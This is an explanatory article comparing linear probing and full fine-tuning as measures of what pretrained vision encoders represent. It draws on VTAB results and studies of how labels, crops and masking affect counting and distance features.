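# Linear probing and full fine-tuning as measures of what a pretrained vision model encodes

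## What do a linear probe and full fine-tuning each measure?

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has learned from a large collection of images before being given a specific task. Its core is the encoder, which turns an image into vectors, or lists of numbers. Researchers have two standard ways to measure how well an encoder suits a new task. In a linear probe, they leave the encoder unchanged and train a single linear layer on its output. In full fine-tuning, they add the same kind of layer but also train every weight in the encoder. The two accuracies are usually fairly close when the task is to name what an ordinary photograph shows. The gap is larger on structured tasks, whose labels describe the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains, how far away they are or which way they face. On these tasks, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured an average accuracy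 of 27% with a linear probe and 48% with full fine-tuning for one widely used encoder.

We can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the encoder already represented counts and distances or learned them during fine-tuning. This is because of how linear probing and fine-tuning work.

### From image to feature vector

Many current encoders are vision transformers, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. If the input to their base model, ViT-B/16, is a 224-by-224-pixel picture of five blocks on a table, the model cuts it into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, and the sum is a patch token. One extra token,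 the class token or CLS, belongs to no patch. It starts out the same for every image and serves to collect a summary.

The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention adds to every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so even in the first layer a patch at the left edge of the table can draw on one at the right edge. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The final output still includes 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528 numbers, the same as in the original picture.

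A classifier needs one vector per image, usually the final CLS token or the average of the patch tokens. Either is called a pooled feature. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that both work about equally well, provided each gets its own learning rate. Both also reduce 150,528 numbers to 768 and discard the patch grid. A pooled feature has no separate entry for each patch, so any information about position must be in the values that the layers computed before pooling.

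Convolutional networks, which are older than transformers, slide small learned filters across the image. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions and treats every position the same way, whereas a transformer has to learn most spatial regularities from data.

### Kinds of pretraining

Two encoders with the same architecture can produce very different features if they were pretrained on different tasks. Five kinds of pretraining are relevant here.

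- Supervised pretraining uses human labels. The network learns to predict each image's category, often on ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 categories) or the larger ImageNet-21k.
- Self-supervised pretraining does without labels. Encoders of the DINO family learn to produce matching outputs for different crops of one image, and the later versions also predict features of hidden patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, drew most of their training images from a curated set of about 1.7 billion.
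- Image-text pretraining learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, CLIP learns to pick the N true pairs out of the N × N possible ones.
- Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides most of the picture, typically 75% of the patches, and trains the encoder together with a small decoder to fill in the missing pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, throw the decoder away after pretraining.
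- Classical autoencoders compress the whole image into a compact code and rebuild it from there. The compressing half then serves as the encoder.

None of these tasks has the number of objects as its target, though a caption may happen to mention it.

### The two procedures

Let h(x; θ) be the pooled feature of image x when the encoder has weights θ, and let θ₀ be the weights that pretraining produced. For a task with K possible answers, the linear layer consists of a matrix W with K rows and a vector b of K offsets. It computes one score per answer, Wh + b. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. With n labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ), the linear probe solves

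minimise over W and b:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( softmax(W h(xᵢ; θ₀) + b), yᵢ )

and full fine-tuning solves

minimise over W, b and θ, starting from θ = θ₀:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( softmax(W h(xᵢ; θ) + b), yᵢ )

The probe is logistic regression on the encoder's pooled features, which is how the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines it. When the target is a quantity, such as a distance in metres, the probe omits the softmax and uses squared error as its loss.

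The two formulas differ in where θ₀ appears. In the probe's formula it is inside the sum, so every term depends on what pretraining produced. In fine-tuning it is only the starting point of the search, and a perfect optimiser would reach the same lowest training loss from any starting point. In practice, training is short and labels are few, so the starting point does matter, often a great deal. A fine-tuned score therefore describes how good a starting point θ₀ is for learning the task, while a probe's score describes the pretrained features as they are.

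The probe is also more repeatable than fine-tuning. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pointed out that training a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Two laboratories using the same features, labels and regularisation should get practically the same result. Fine-tuning doesn't have this guarantee, and its result can change with the learning rate and the length of training.

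The two methods also differ in how many parameters they train. Suppose the task is to count the blocks in a picture, from one to eight, using ViT-B/16, whose encoder has 85.8 million weights. The probe trains 8 × 768 weights and 8 offsets, a total of 6,152 parameters. With 100 categories, it would train 76,900. Fine-tuning for the block task trains the same 6,152 parameters plus the encoder's 85.8 million, about 14,000 times as many as the probe.

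Fine-tuning can leave θ at θ₀, so its best possible training loss is never worse than the probe's. The probe can still do better on new images, because a network of that size can memorise a small training set. This is a risk in VTAB-1k, the main version of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which allows only 1,000 labelled images for each of 19 tasks. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019). In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the probe beat full fine-tuning on one of the seven natural-image tasks, one of the four specialized tasks (medical and satellite images), and none of the eight structured tasks.

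Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of a masked autoencoder's decoder, which they discard before evaluation. Going from one decoder block to eight raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% with a linear probe, but only from 84.8% to 84.9% with fine-tuning. They attribute this to the encoder's last layers specialising in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task, but a probe must use them as they are. Across their design variations, they found the two scores largely uncorrelated.

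### Where probes came from, and their two uses

Alain and Bengio wanted to observe the inside of a classifier, not rank encoders, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of ImageNet images. The error fell almost continuously through the layers, to 31% at the last one they probed.

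A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer's output, not how much information the output contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can preserve or lose information about the image but cannot add any. Probe accuracy still rises with depth because successive layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph.

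They also found that, on a dataset of handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything.

The most common use of linear probes has since become ranking encoders. The standard argument for this use comes from Radford and colleagues, who said that fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can mask what pretraining failed to learn, while a linear classifier is too limited to compensate for those failures. They also had a practical reason, since comparing 66 models on 27 datasets meant tuning 1,782 evaluations. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to language models. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) freezes the encoder because a fine-tuned score reflects both the quality of pretraining and the effect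 of tuning.

Zhai and colleagues disagreed, arguing that linear evaluation is a poor proxy for how well a representation adapts to unseen tasks with few labels, which is their standard for a good one. Some of their encoders, trained with only a tenth of the ImageNet labels plus a self-supervised task, came within one or two points of the fully supervised encoder after fine-tuning but trailed it by four or five under a linear probe. They interpreted this to mean that these encoders extract useful features "just without linear separability". Much of this disagreement is about what an encoder is for, since probe accuracy matters to someone who plans to run one frozen encoder for dozens of tasks but not much to someone who will retrain it.

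Even when used only for ranking, a probe score depends on where in the network the probe is attached. While training DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues tracked one linear probe that classified images from the CLS token and another that labelled image regions from the patch tokens. Image classification kept improving, but region labelling began to decline after roughly 200,000 training steps, until they added a correction. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed eight points inside every layer of 15 vision models, averaging the patch tokens each time. The final layer's output, where probes are usually attached, was seldom the best point. For the four models with about 300 million weights, the best point scored 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points higher on average. These gains are upper bounds, because Odonnat and colleagues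 chose the best point by its test score. The best point was most often the activations inside the feedforward network, but some of the gain there may come simply from their vectors being longer than the layer's output, which gives the probe more weights to work with.

The other use is interpretation. A researcher chooses a property the network may never have been trained to predict, such as the number of pedestrians in a street, and takes a successful probe as a sign that the network encodes it, though the word "encodes" is problematic.

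### Three meanings of "the model encodes the count"

A person who says that the model encodes the number of blocks on the table may mean that the information is present in the features, so that some function, however complicated, could tell pictures with five blocks from pictures with six. This is a weak claim, because the raw pixels satisfy it, as does the printout of the lion. It is less trivial for the pooled feature, because 768 numbers need not preserve everything in the picture. Fine-tuning doesn't test whether the count was present in the pretrained features, even if the network counts well afterward. Retraining starts again from the pixels, and training on the new labels may have built a route from pixels to count that pretraining never did.

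A stronger claim is that the count is linearly accessible, meaning that a linear readout of the frozen features can recover it on pictures that weren't used to train the readout. In the block example, some W and b give "five" the highest score when there are five blocks. A linear probe tests for this kind of access. Success also shows that the count is present, but if the probe fails, the count may be missing or may be in a form that no single linear layer can extract. A model can pass the test without having an orderly internal scale for number, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) treats probe accuracy as neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation in that stricter sense.

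Or the speaker may mean that the model uses the count. In CLIP, for example, the part of the feature that encodes "five" would affect how well the picture matches the caption "five blocks on a table". Neither probing nor fine-tuning tests this. A probe is added from outside, and the model's own later computations may not use the pattern that the probe picks up.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied models that join a vision encoder to a language model and answer questions about images. They used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differed in only one property, such as the number of objects, and trained linear probes throughout each model. Sometimes a probe could read the property but the model still answered incorrectly, which they call a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual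 failure when the probe finds nothing, but they note that this means only that the property is not linearly encoded, so the information may still be present in another form. A cognitive failure shows that the information did not reach the output correctly, but the model may still have made some use of it.

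## How large is the gap on natural images, counting and distance?

VTAB is convenient for measuring the gap because it covers naming objects, counting them and judging their distance in the same format. Zhai and colleagues turned all 19 tasks into classification, so every encoder gets the same kind of output layer, the same search over training settings and the same score, the percentage of test images it classifies correctly. Encoders may not be pretrained on any of the tasks' images, even without the labels.

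### The tasks

The natural group has seven tasks on ordinary photographs. Six involve classifying objects (Caltech101 and CIFAR-100), textures (DTD), flowers (Flowers102), cat and dog breeds (Pets) and scenes (Sun397). The seventh, SVHN, involves identifying the digit in a photograph of a house number. The specialized group has two tasks on satellite and aerial images and two on medical images, one of lymph nodes under a microscope and one of the retina. The eight structured tasks are about layout, mostly in computer-generated scenes.

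| Structured task | Images | Label | Possible answers | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr-Count | rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes | number of objects | 8 | 12.5% |
| Clevr-Dist | the same scenes | depth of the closest object, in bins | 6 | 16.7% |
| DMLab | frames from a 3D maze | distance to an object (close, far, very far) and whether its reward is positive or negative | 6 | 16.7% |
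| KITTI-Dist | street scenes from a moving car | depth of the nearest vehicle, in bins | 4 | 25.0% |
| dSprites-Location | one flat black-and-white shape | horizontal position, in bins | 16 | 6.3% |
| dSprites-Orientation | the same shapes | angle of the shape, in bins | 16 | 6.3% |
| SmallNORB-Azimuth | toys seen from different angles | horizontal angle, in steps of 20° | 18 | 5.6% |
| SmallNORB-Elevation | the same toys | camera elevation from 30° to 70°, in steps of 5° | 9 | 11.1% |

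The last column shows the accuracy expected from guessing evenly among the answers, which averages 12.5%. A model that always gives the most common answer can score higher if the answers are unevenly distributed. One encoder in the study scored 24.5% on Clevr-Dist after fine-tuning, both with 1,000 labels and with all 70,000. It was most likely giving the same answer every time, so 24.5% is probably a better baseline for that task than 16.7%.

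Zhai and colleagues also gave six of the tasks to people. Each person saw 20 examples per class, with no explanation, and had to work out what the examples in each class had in common. They scored 99% on Clevr-Count but only 49% on a version of DMLab reduced to its three distances, where guessing would give 33%. These scores can't be compared with a model's because the training conditions differ too much, but they show that the counts are clearly visible in the images. Some of the errors on DMLab may come from noise in the data.

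Accuracy is a crude measure for counts and distances because it treats "six" and "one" as equally wrong when there are five objects. As a check, the study also scored the encoders with quadratic kappa, which penalises an answer by the square of its distance from the right one. The ranking of the encoders hardly changed, but the check covered only the ranking, so a large gap in accuracy may still overstate how far off a probe's answers are.

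### How the study tuned each method

For the main comparison, Zhai and colleagues ran a light search with four runs per task, combining a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01 with 2,500 or 10,000 training steps. They chose the setting that did best on validation images, trained again with it, and reported the median test score of three runs. They searched the same four settings for linear probes.

VTAB-1k nominally divides its 1,000 labels into 800 for training and 200 for choosing the settings. In the light search, however, the researchers chose the settings on each task's regular, larger validation set, a choice they call "somewhat unrealistic". This made the scores less noisy, but the 1,000-label results therefore drew on more than 1,000 labels.

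A larger search tried 100 random combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, image size and other settings. It was run for fine-tuning and training from random weights, but not for linear probes.

### The scores of a supervised ResNet-50

The table below shows results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels, with a pooled feature of 2,048 numbers. All scores come from the light search of Zhai and colleagues, and each group's row is the unweighted average of its tasks' scores.

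| Accuracy (%) | Linear, 1,000 labels | Fine-tuned, 1,000 labels | Linear, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six natural tasks (without SVHN) | 68.9 | 70.3 | 81.1 | about 84.5 |
| SVHN | 50.5 | 86.3 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Four specialized tasks | 77.8 | 82.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Eight structured tasks | 38.6 | 51.1 | 61.9 | 92.9 |
| – Clevr-Count | 40.7 | 41.8 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| – Clevr-Dist | 38.2 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 92.1 |
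| – DMLab | 36.7 | 42.7 | 50.6 | 76.4 |
| – KITTI-Dist | 67.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| – dSprites-Location | 42.7 | 81.0 | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| – dSprites-Orientation | 37.1 | 47.3 | 62.2 | 96.4 |
| – SmallNORB-Azimuth | 20.4 | 32.6 | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| – SmallNORB-Elevation | 25.6 | 35.8 | 44.1 | 97.7 |

With 1,000 labels, fine-tuning beats linear probing by only 1.5 points on the six category tasks, and the probe is slightly ahead on textures and scenes. On the structured tasks, fine-tuning leads by 12.5 points. Much of that gap comes from dSprites-Location, where fine-tuning leads by 38 points.

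More labels help both methods but widen the gap, to about 3 points on the category tasks and to 31 on the structured tasks. With all 70,000 labels, the probe miscounts the objects in 38% of Clevr pictures, while the fine-tuned network miscounts them in 0.2%. The same network also reaches that level without pretraining. The probe gets even the horizontal position of a single shape on an empty background wrong about a quarter of the time, after training on more than 660,000 images.

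One would expect this if the frozen features set the limit, since extra labels can't change them. For Clevr-Count the linear layer has 16,392 parameters, few enough to estimate quite well from 70,000 images. Four training settings may have been too few to bring every probe close to its best, but a poorly chosen learning rate seems unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points.

The gap on the specialized tasks is closer to the gap on the category tasks. On the lymph-node images, the probe scores slightly higher than the fine-tuned network with either number of labels. The retina scores are hard to interpret because several of the weakest models in the study score exactly 73.6%, which is probably the score for always answering "no disease". With 1,000 labels, both the probe (65.1%) and the fine-tuned network (72.6%) score below that.

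### Three exceptions

SVHN, a natural task, has a gap of 36 points at 1,000 labels and alone accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the two methods on the natural group. A likely reason is that training on ImageNet's labels does little to make a network encode which digit is in a picture. If so, the size of the gap depends less on whether the images are photographs than on whether the new labels resemble the pretraining categories.

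The size of the gap also depends on the encoder. BigBiGAN, which learns features without labels alongside an image generator, scores 69.8% on SVHN with a probe and 76.8% after fine-tuning. Its gap is only 7 points because its probe accuracy is much higher and its fine-tuned accuracy is lower.

On Clevr-Count with 1,000 labels, the gap nearly disappears, at 40.7% against 41.8%, because fine-tuning did badly. The heavier search raised the fine-tuning score to 78.8%. Two encoders that had combined ImageNet labels with a self-supervised task rose from below 50% to above 96%. Zhai and colleagues didn't isolate which setting made the difference. Longer training probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because they found that most runs get close to their best within 1,000 steps.

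Across the eight structured tasks, the heavier search raised the supervised encoder's fine-tuned average from 51.1% to 64.6%. On the six category tasks, its average fell slightly, to 68.8%. The heavier search gave fine-tuning 100 attempts while the probe had four, so the 26-point difference between 64.6% and the probe's 38.6% is not a fair comparison. But the improvement shows that the original 12.5-point gap on the structured tasks at 1,000 labels depends heavily on how much effort goes into tuning the network.

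On KITTI-Dist, a distance task, the gap is only 6 to 8 points. There are several possible reasons. The images are real street scenes, which are closer to ImageNet's photographs than a rendered maze is, and the four distance bins are coarse. KITTI-Dist is also the smallest structured dataset, with 5,711 training images, so fine-tuning has less data to learn from. Even the heavier search reached only 81.0% using all of them. The scores don't show which reason matters most, but frozen features can judge some distances fairly well.

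### The gap in vision transformers

Vision transformers have a similar gap. Two recent papers on adapting these models reprint 2022 baselines for ViT-B/16 with 1,000 labels per task: *Layer-Specific Prompt Fusion Discovery via Differentiable Search in Vision Foundation Models* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The supervised version is the encoder from the comparison by Jia and colleagues. MoCo v3 is a self-supervised method that learns to match different crops of the same image. Swin-Base, which only Xiao and colleagues include, is a transformer that computes attention within local windows.

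| Linear / fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Natural (7 tasks) | Specialized (4) | Structured (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, supervised on ImageNet-21k | 68.9 / 75.9 | 77.2 / 83.4 | 26.8 / 47.6 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 67.5 / 72.0 | 81.1 / 84.7 | 30.3 / 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, masked autoencoding (MAE) | 18.9 / 59.3 | 53.7 / 79.7 | 23.7 / 53.8 |
| Swin-Base | 73.5 / 79.1 | 80.8 / 86.2 | 33.5 / 59.7 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 has a gap of nearly 21 points on the structured tasks, where its probe scores on average only about twice as high as random guessing. The ResNet-50 has a smaller gap with the same number of labels, but its pretraining and tuning were also different, so the architecture may not be the cause. The natural-image averages here include SVHN, so they probably overstate the gap for ordinary categories.

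MAE is an exception to the usual pattern, with a gap of 40 points on natural images. Its pretraining doesn't require it to separate categories in a way that a linear layer could use. He and colleagues' explanation was that the last layers specialise in reconstruction, and Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) found support for this in larger masked models in *MIM-Refiner*. Features in the middle of the encoder were the best at grouping images by category, and the last layers got worse at it. Linear probing and fine-tuning therefore give similar results on natural images only when the final features already group images by category.

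Some of MAE's 40-point gap may come from the way the probe was trained. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) found that rescaling the features before the linear layer makes a large difference for some encoders, especially those trained on masked images, and little difference for others. A masked autoencoder's very low probe score can therefore be partly due to badly scaled features.

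A method that keeps the pretrained weights frozen can outscore full fine-tuning when only 1,000 labels are available. Xiao and colleagues froze the weights of the supervised ViT-B/16 and trained extra vectors that mix with the tokens inside each layer. This method trains under 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but it is not a probe because it changes what the layers compute. It reached 62.55% on the structured tasks, which include counting and distance, 15 points above full fine-tuning.

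The ResNet-50 scores date from 2019 and the transformer baselines from 2022, well before encoders such as DINOv3. These figures are good evidence that a large gap can occur, but the gap for a current encoder could be larger or smaller.

### Do the two methods rank encoders in the same order?

In VTAB, the best encoder under linear probing is often not the best under full fine-tuning, so the gap can matter to someone choosing between encoders. Zhai and colleagues compared the two rankings task by task and found low agreement on many datasets, particularly specialized and structured ones.

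The paper's example is the discriminator of the image generator Cond-BigGAN, the part trained to tell real images from generated ones. With linear probes and 1,000 labels, it beat two self-supervised encoders on average, but after fine-tuning it fell about 15 points behind them. Fine-tuning failed on some tasks, which weakens this evidence. The discriminator scored 2% on textures and 6% on dSprites-Location, no better than guessing.

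The less dramatic case of two encoders, Rotation and Exemplar, is more convincing. Rotation learned to tell how far an image had been turned, and Exemplar learned to recognize altered versions of the same image. Their averages on the structured tasks with 1,000 labels are as follows.

| Encoder | Linear (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BigBiGAN | 43.4 | 51.3 |
| Rotation | 41.8 | 55.5 |
| Exemplar | 40.3 | 54.8 |
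| Supervised on ImageNet | 38.6 | 51.1 |

BigBiGAN has the best linear probe score, but after fine-tuning it only matches the supervised encoder and scores below the other two. None of the four encoders had collapsed.

For object categories, later evidence is more favourable to probes. Marks and colleagues tested 26 self-supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet, on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A linear probe on ImageNet was the best single predictor of how the models would rank elsewhere, with an average correlation of 0.85. That average favours probes somewhat, since the scores to be predicted included probe scores. But a probe on ImageNet also predicted fine-tuned rankings on other datasets better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did. The best predictor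 of those fine-tuned rankings was fine-tuning with a tenth of the ImageNet labels.

This is consistent with the VTAB result, because the later study's datasets all test category recognition, while probing and fine-tuning disagreed in VTAB mostly on other kinds of task. The evidence supports using a probe as a low-compute way to rank encoders for recognizing categories, but not for counting or estimating distance.

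Marks and colleagues also questioned the common view that encoders trained to reconstruct images do relatively badly under a probe because of their pretraining. Most such encoders are transformers, and two other methods, DINO and MoCo v3, showed the same shift towards better fine-tuning with a transformer instead of a ResNet-50. The architecture may well contribute to the gap, but it can't explain all of it. In the 2022 baselines, MAE has a gap of 40 points on natural images and MoCo v3 has a gap of 4.5 points, although both use the same ViT-B/16.

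Rankings can also seem to disagree because researchers use different tasks for the two methods. Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned on all 19 VTAB tasks but ran linear probes only on the six natural tasks other than SVHN. They left the rest out of probing because those datasets look quite unlike ImageNet and "benefit heavily from fine-tuning". This is a sensible way to test encoders meant for recognizing categories, but it omits probe scores for the tasks where the gap is largest.

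For the larger ViT-L/16, the probing average covers six tasks and the fine-tuning average covers 19, so a change in ranking between them can come from the added tasks rather than from fine-tuning. With probes on the six tasks, MAE averages 83.0%, behind the self-supervised encoders iBOT (87.6%) and Mugs (87.9%). It still trails on those six tasks after fine-tuning, with 71.2% against nearly 78% for each of the others. Across all 19 tasks, fine-tuned MAE leads with 73.7%, against 70.8% for iBOT and 68.0% for Mugs. Its lead comes from the added tasks, above all the structured ones, where it averages 68.5% against 57.3% for iBOT and 51.0% for Mugs.

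## Why do frozen features suit categories better than counts and distances?

Part of the reason may be that the encoder learned little about counts and distances in pretraining, since naming an object rarely depends on either. The form of the answer may also matter. A linear layer on averaged patch tokens can only add up contributions from the patches, and neither a count nor the distance to the closest object is a simple sum of that kind. Most structured tasks also use rendered scenes that look very unlike ImageNet's photographs, so the encoder may work poorly on them whatever the question. Each explanation fits some tasks better than others.

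### What labels and crops leave out

Photographs of one beagle near the camera and of three beagles across a field have the same ImageNet label. Supervised training lowers the loss by raising the score for "beagle" on both, and a feature that distinguishes them by number or distance doesn't help with that. Such a feature can help when number or distance correlates with the category, as with animals that usually appear in herds.

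Such a feature could still survive training. The supervised ResNet-50 in VTAB has 2,048 pooled features, which its ImageNet classifier turns into 1,000 scores, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score. The network could encode a count in one of those directions without raising the loss, but doing so wouldn't lower the loss, so training does not favor it.

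Self-supervised training on altered views can more directly discourage a model from encoding layout. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) describes the training recipe for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The recipe takes large crops that cover 32% to 100% of a picture and small crops that cover 5% to 32%, resizes them to fixed sizes, flips some of them left to right and changes their colours. If a picture shows five blocks, a small crop may contain only one, yet training pulls the model's output for that crop towards its output for a crop with all five. Resizing also interferes with cues to distance, because enlarging a crop of half the picture's area to full size makes every block look about 1.4 times as wide, as if the camera had moved closer.

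### Labels lower the probe's accuracy on distance

VTAB tests the effect of labels fairly directly. Zhai and colleagues tested two self-supervised encoders, Rotation and Exemplar, along with versions of both that added labels for a tenth of the ImageNet images. The table gives linear-probe accuracy with 1,000 labels per task. It also includes a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to rebuild each image from a short, slightly noisy code.

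| Linear probe, 1,000 labels (%) | Six category tasks | Clevr-Dist | dSprites-Location | Clevr-Count | KITTI-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 12 | 51.4 | 61.0 | 27.0 | 39.1 |
| BigBiGAN | 52 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 45.2 | 62.8 |
| Rotation | 36 | 50.9 | 60.0 | 41.2 | 60.3 |
| Rotation + 10% of labels | 61 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 56.8 |
| Exemplar | 36 | 49.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| Exemplar + 10% of labels | 61 | 39.7 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 64.2 |
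| Supervised, all labels | 69 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 67.7 |

In both cases the labels raised the category average by about 25 points but lowered accuracy on Clevr-Dist by 10 to 12 points and on dSprites-Location by 15 to 25.

The same division on Clevr-Dist appears across the whole study. Probes on the six encoders trained to predict ImageNet labels score between 35.7% and 42.3%, while those on the ten trained without labels score between 46.6% and 55.2%. Zhai and colleagues point out that linear probes are also sensitive to pretraining details such as regularisation, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But such details are unlikely to have separated the two groups so completely by chance.

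The most striking case is the VAE, whose features are nearly useless for categories but whose probe beats the supervised encoder's by 13 points on Clevr-Dist and 18 on dSprites-Location. This is probably because the VAE has to redraw each object in the right place, and drawing it elsewhere gets many pixels wrong. But rebuilding the image doesn't make every aspect of layout linearly accessible. The VAE trails the supervised encoder by 14 points on Clevr-Count, and on dSprites-Orientation it scores 11.1% to the supervised encoder's 37.1%.

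The VAE's advantage also shrinks with more labels. With each task's full training set, the VAE scores 57.3% on Clevr-Dist and the supervised features score 55.1%. On dSprites-Location, the scores are 79.7% and 75.4%. The supervised features therefore contain position and distance in a partly linear form, but the probe needs more examples to use it, which explains much of their disadvantage.

An encoder can capture both distance and category. BigBiGAN has the best Clevr-Dist score and still averages 52% on the category tasks.

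Counting doesn't fit the explanation nearly as well. Adding labels barely changed Rotation's score on Clevr-Count, although it lowered Exemplar's by 10 points. The highest and lowest Clevr-Count scores in the study, 45.4% and 26.8%, both came from encoders that used no labels.

### Crops affect distance more than number

Vision transformers show a similar contrast, with encoders pretrained to match altered views of an image trailing others by more on distance than on counting. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023) introduced I-JEPA, which is trained to predict the features of hidden image blocks from the visible patches, without matching altered views. On Clevr-Dist, linear probes scored 72.4% for both I-JEPA and MAE, against 62.8% for iBOT and 53.4% for DINO, which both match altered views. On Clevr-Count,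 the scores were 86.7% for I-JEPA, 90.5% for MAE, 85.7% for iBOT and 86.6% for DINO.

These encoders differ in size and patch size, which confounds the comparison. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026), a later paper, allows a closer comparison because it lists an I-JEPA encoder with the same ViT-L/16 architecture as iBOT. The two score almost the same on counting, at 85.6% and 85.7%, but I-JEPA scores higher on distance, at 71.2% against 62.8%.

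Giakoumoglou and colleagues write that methods that enforce invariance to views typically discard cues to both the number of objects and their relative distance. Their results support this for distance but not for number. Resizing may explain the difference, since it changes the apparent size of objects, one of the main cues to distance in a single picture. Their method, S-JEPA, learns a range of plausible features for a hidden region instead of making a single prediction. With a ViT-L/16, it scores 89.4% on counting and 73.8% on distance, slightly above I-JEPA on both, though each result comes from a single run.

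MAE's high scores contrast with the 2022 baselines, in which a linear probe on MAE averaged only 24% on the structured tasks. That encoder was a much smaller ViT-B/16, and its probe had 1,000 labels per task, while Assran and colleagues probably used many more. Badly scaled features may also have lowered the earlier probe's score. A low probe score for one MAE encoder doesn't mean that models trained by masked reconstruction don't encode layout.

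Other experiments confirm that the choice of augmentations affects which changes the features are invariant to. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) compares an encoder trained with spatial changes, such as crops and flips, with one trained with changes in appearance, such as colour. Each encoder was highly sensitive to the kind of change it was not trained with. This held for real changes, such as a new pose, as well as for artificial ones. However, training with crops and flips gave more invariance to lighting than training with colour changes did.

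With enough training data, the invariance may matter less. Moutakanni and colleagues trained a version of DINOv2 in which all crops of a picture got the same colour changes, so the images still varied but the encoder wasn't trained to ignore that variation. Like the original, it scored well above 80% on ImageNet with a linear probe. They concluded that augmentation helps mainly by supplying more varied data. Another version, which used only cropping without resizing, also did well. But every version was still trained to match different crops of the same picture, so these experiments don't show whether cropping removes information about the count.

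Attention patterns suggest where in a network spatial detail is lost. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 encoders. From the middle layers on, attention in the label-trained encoder and in CLIP settled into sparse repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning. MAE and BEiT, which both reconstruct hidden parts of the image, kept a mixture of local and long-range attention to the end. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the label-trained encoder and CLIP no longer analyse the scene and instead compute the final output. This is only indirect evidence about the features, because a token can retain spatial information from earlier layers regardless of later attention patterns.

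### The masking experiment

The most controlled evidence on the pretraining objective comes from *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, in which Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained I-JEPA encoders that differed only in which patches were hidden. Each image had 92 hidden patches to predict and 76 visible ones. Depending on the encoder, the hidden patches were scattered at random, arranged in thin strips or grouped into a few large blocks. It is fairly easy to fill in scattered patches from their neighbours, but not the middle of a large block.

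They then trained two linear probes on each frozen encoder. One classified images into 100 ImageNet categories from the average of the patch tokens. The other reconstructed a small 8-by-8-pixel version of each patch from that patch's token. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels (higher is better).

Changing the mask moved the two probes' scores in opposite directions. With random masks, the category probe scored 40.8% and the pixel probe 20.3 dB. With two large blocks, they scored 65.3% and 18.2 dB, a drop in the pixel score that corresponds to about 60% more squared error. Across eight mask patterns, the category score tended to rise as the mask made more coarse content impossible to fill in (rank correlation +0.71), while the pixel score tended to fall (−0.91). If the large blocks had only made training harder, both scores should have changed in the same direction.

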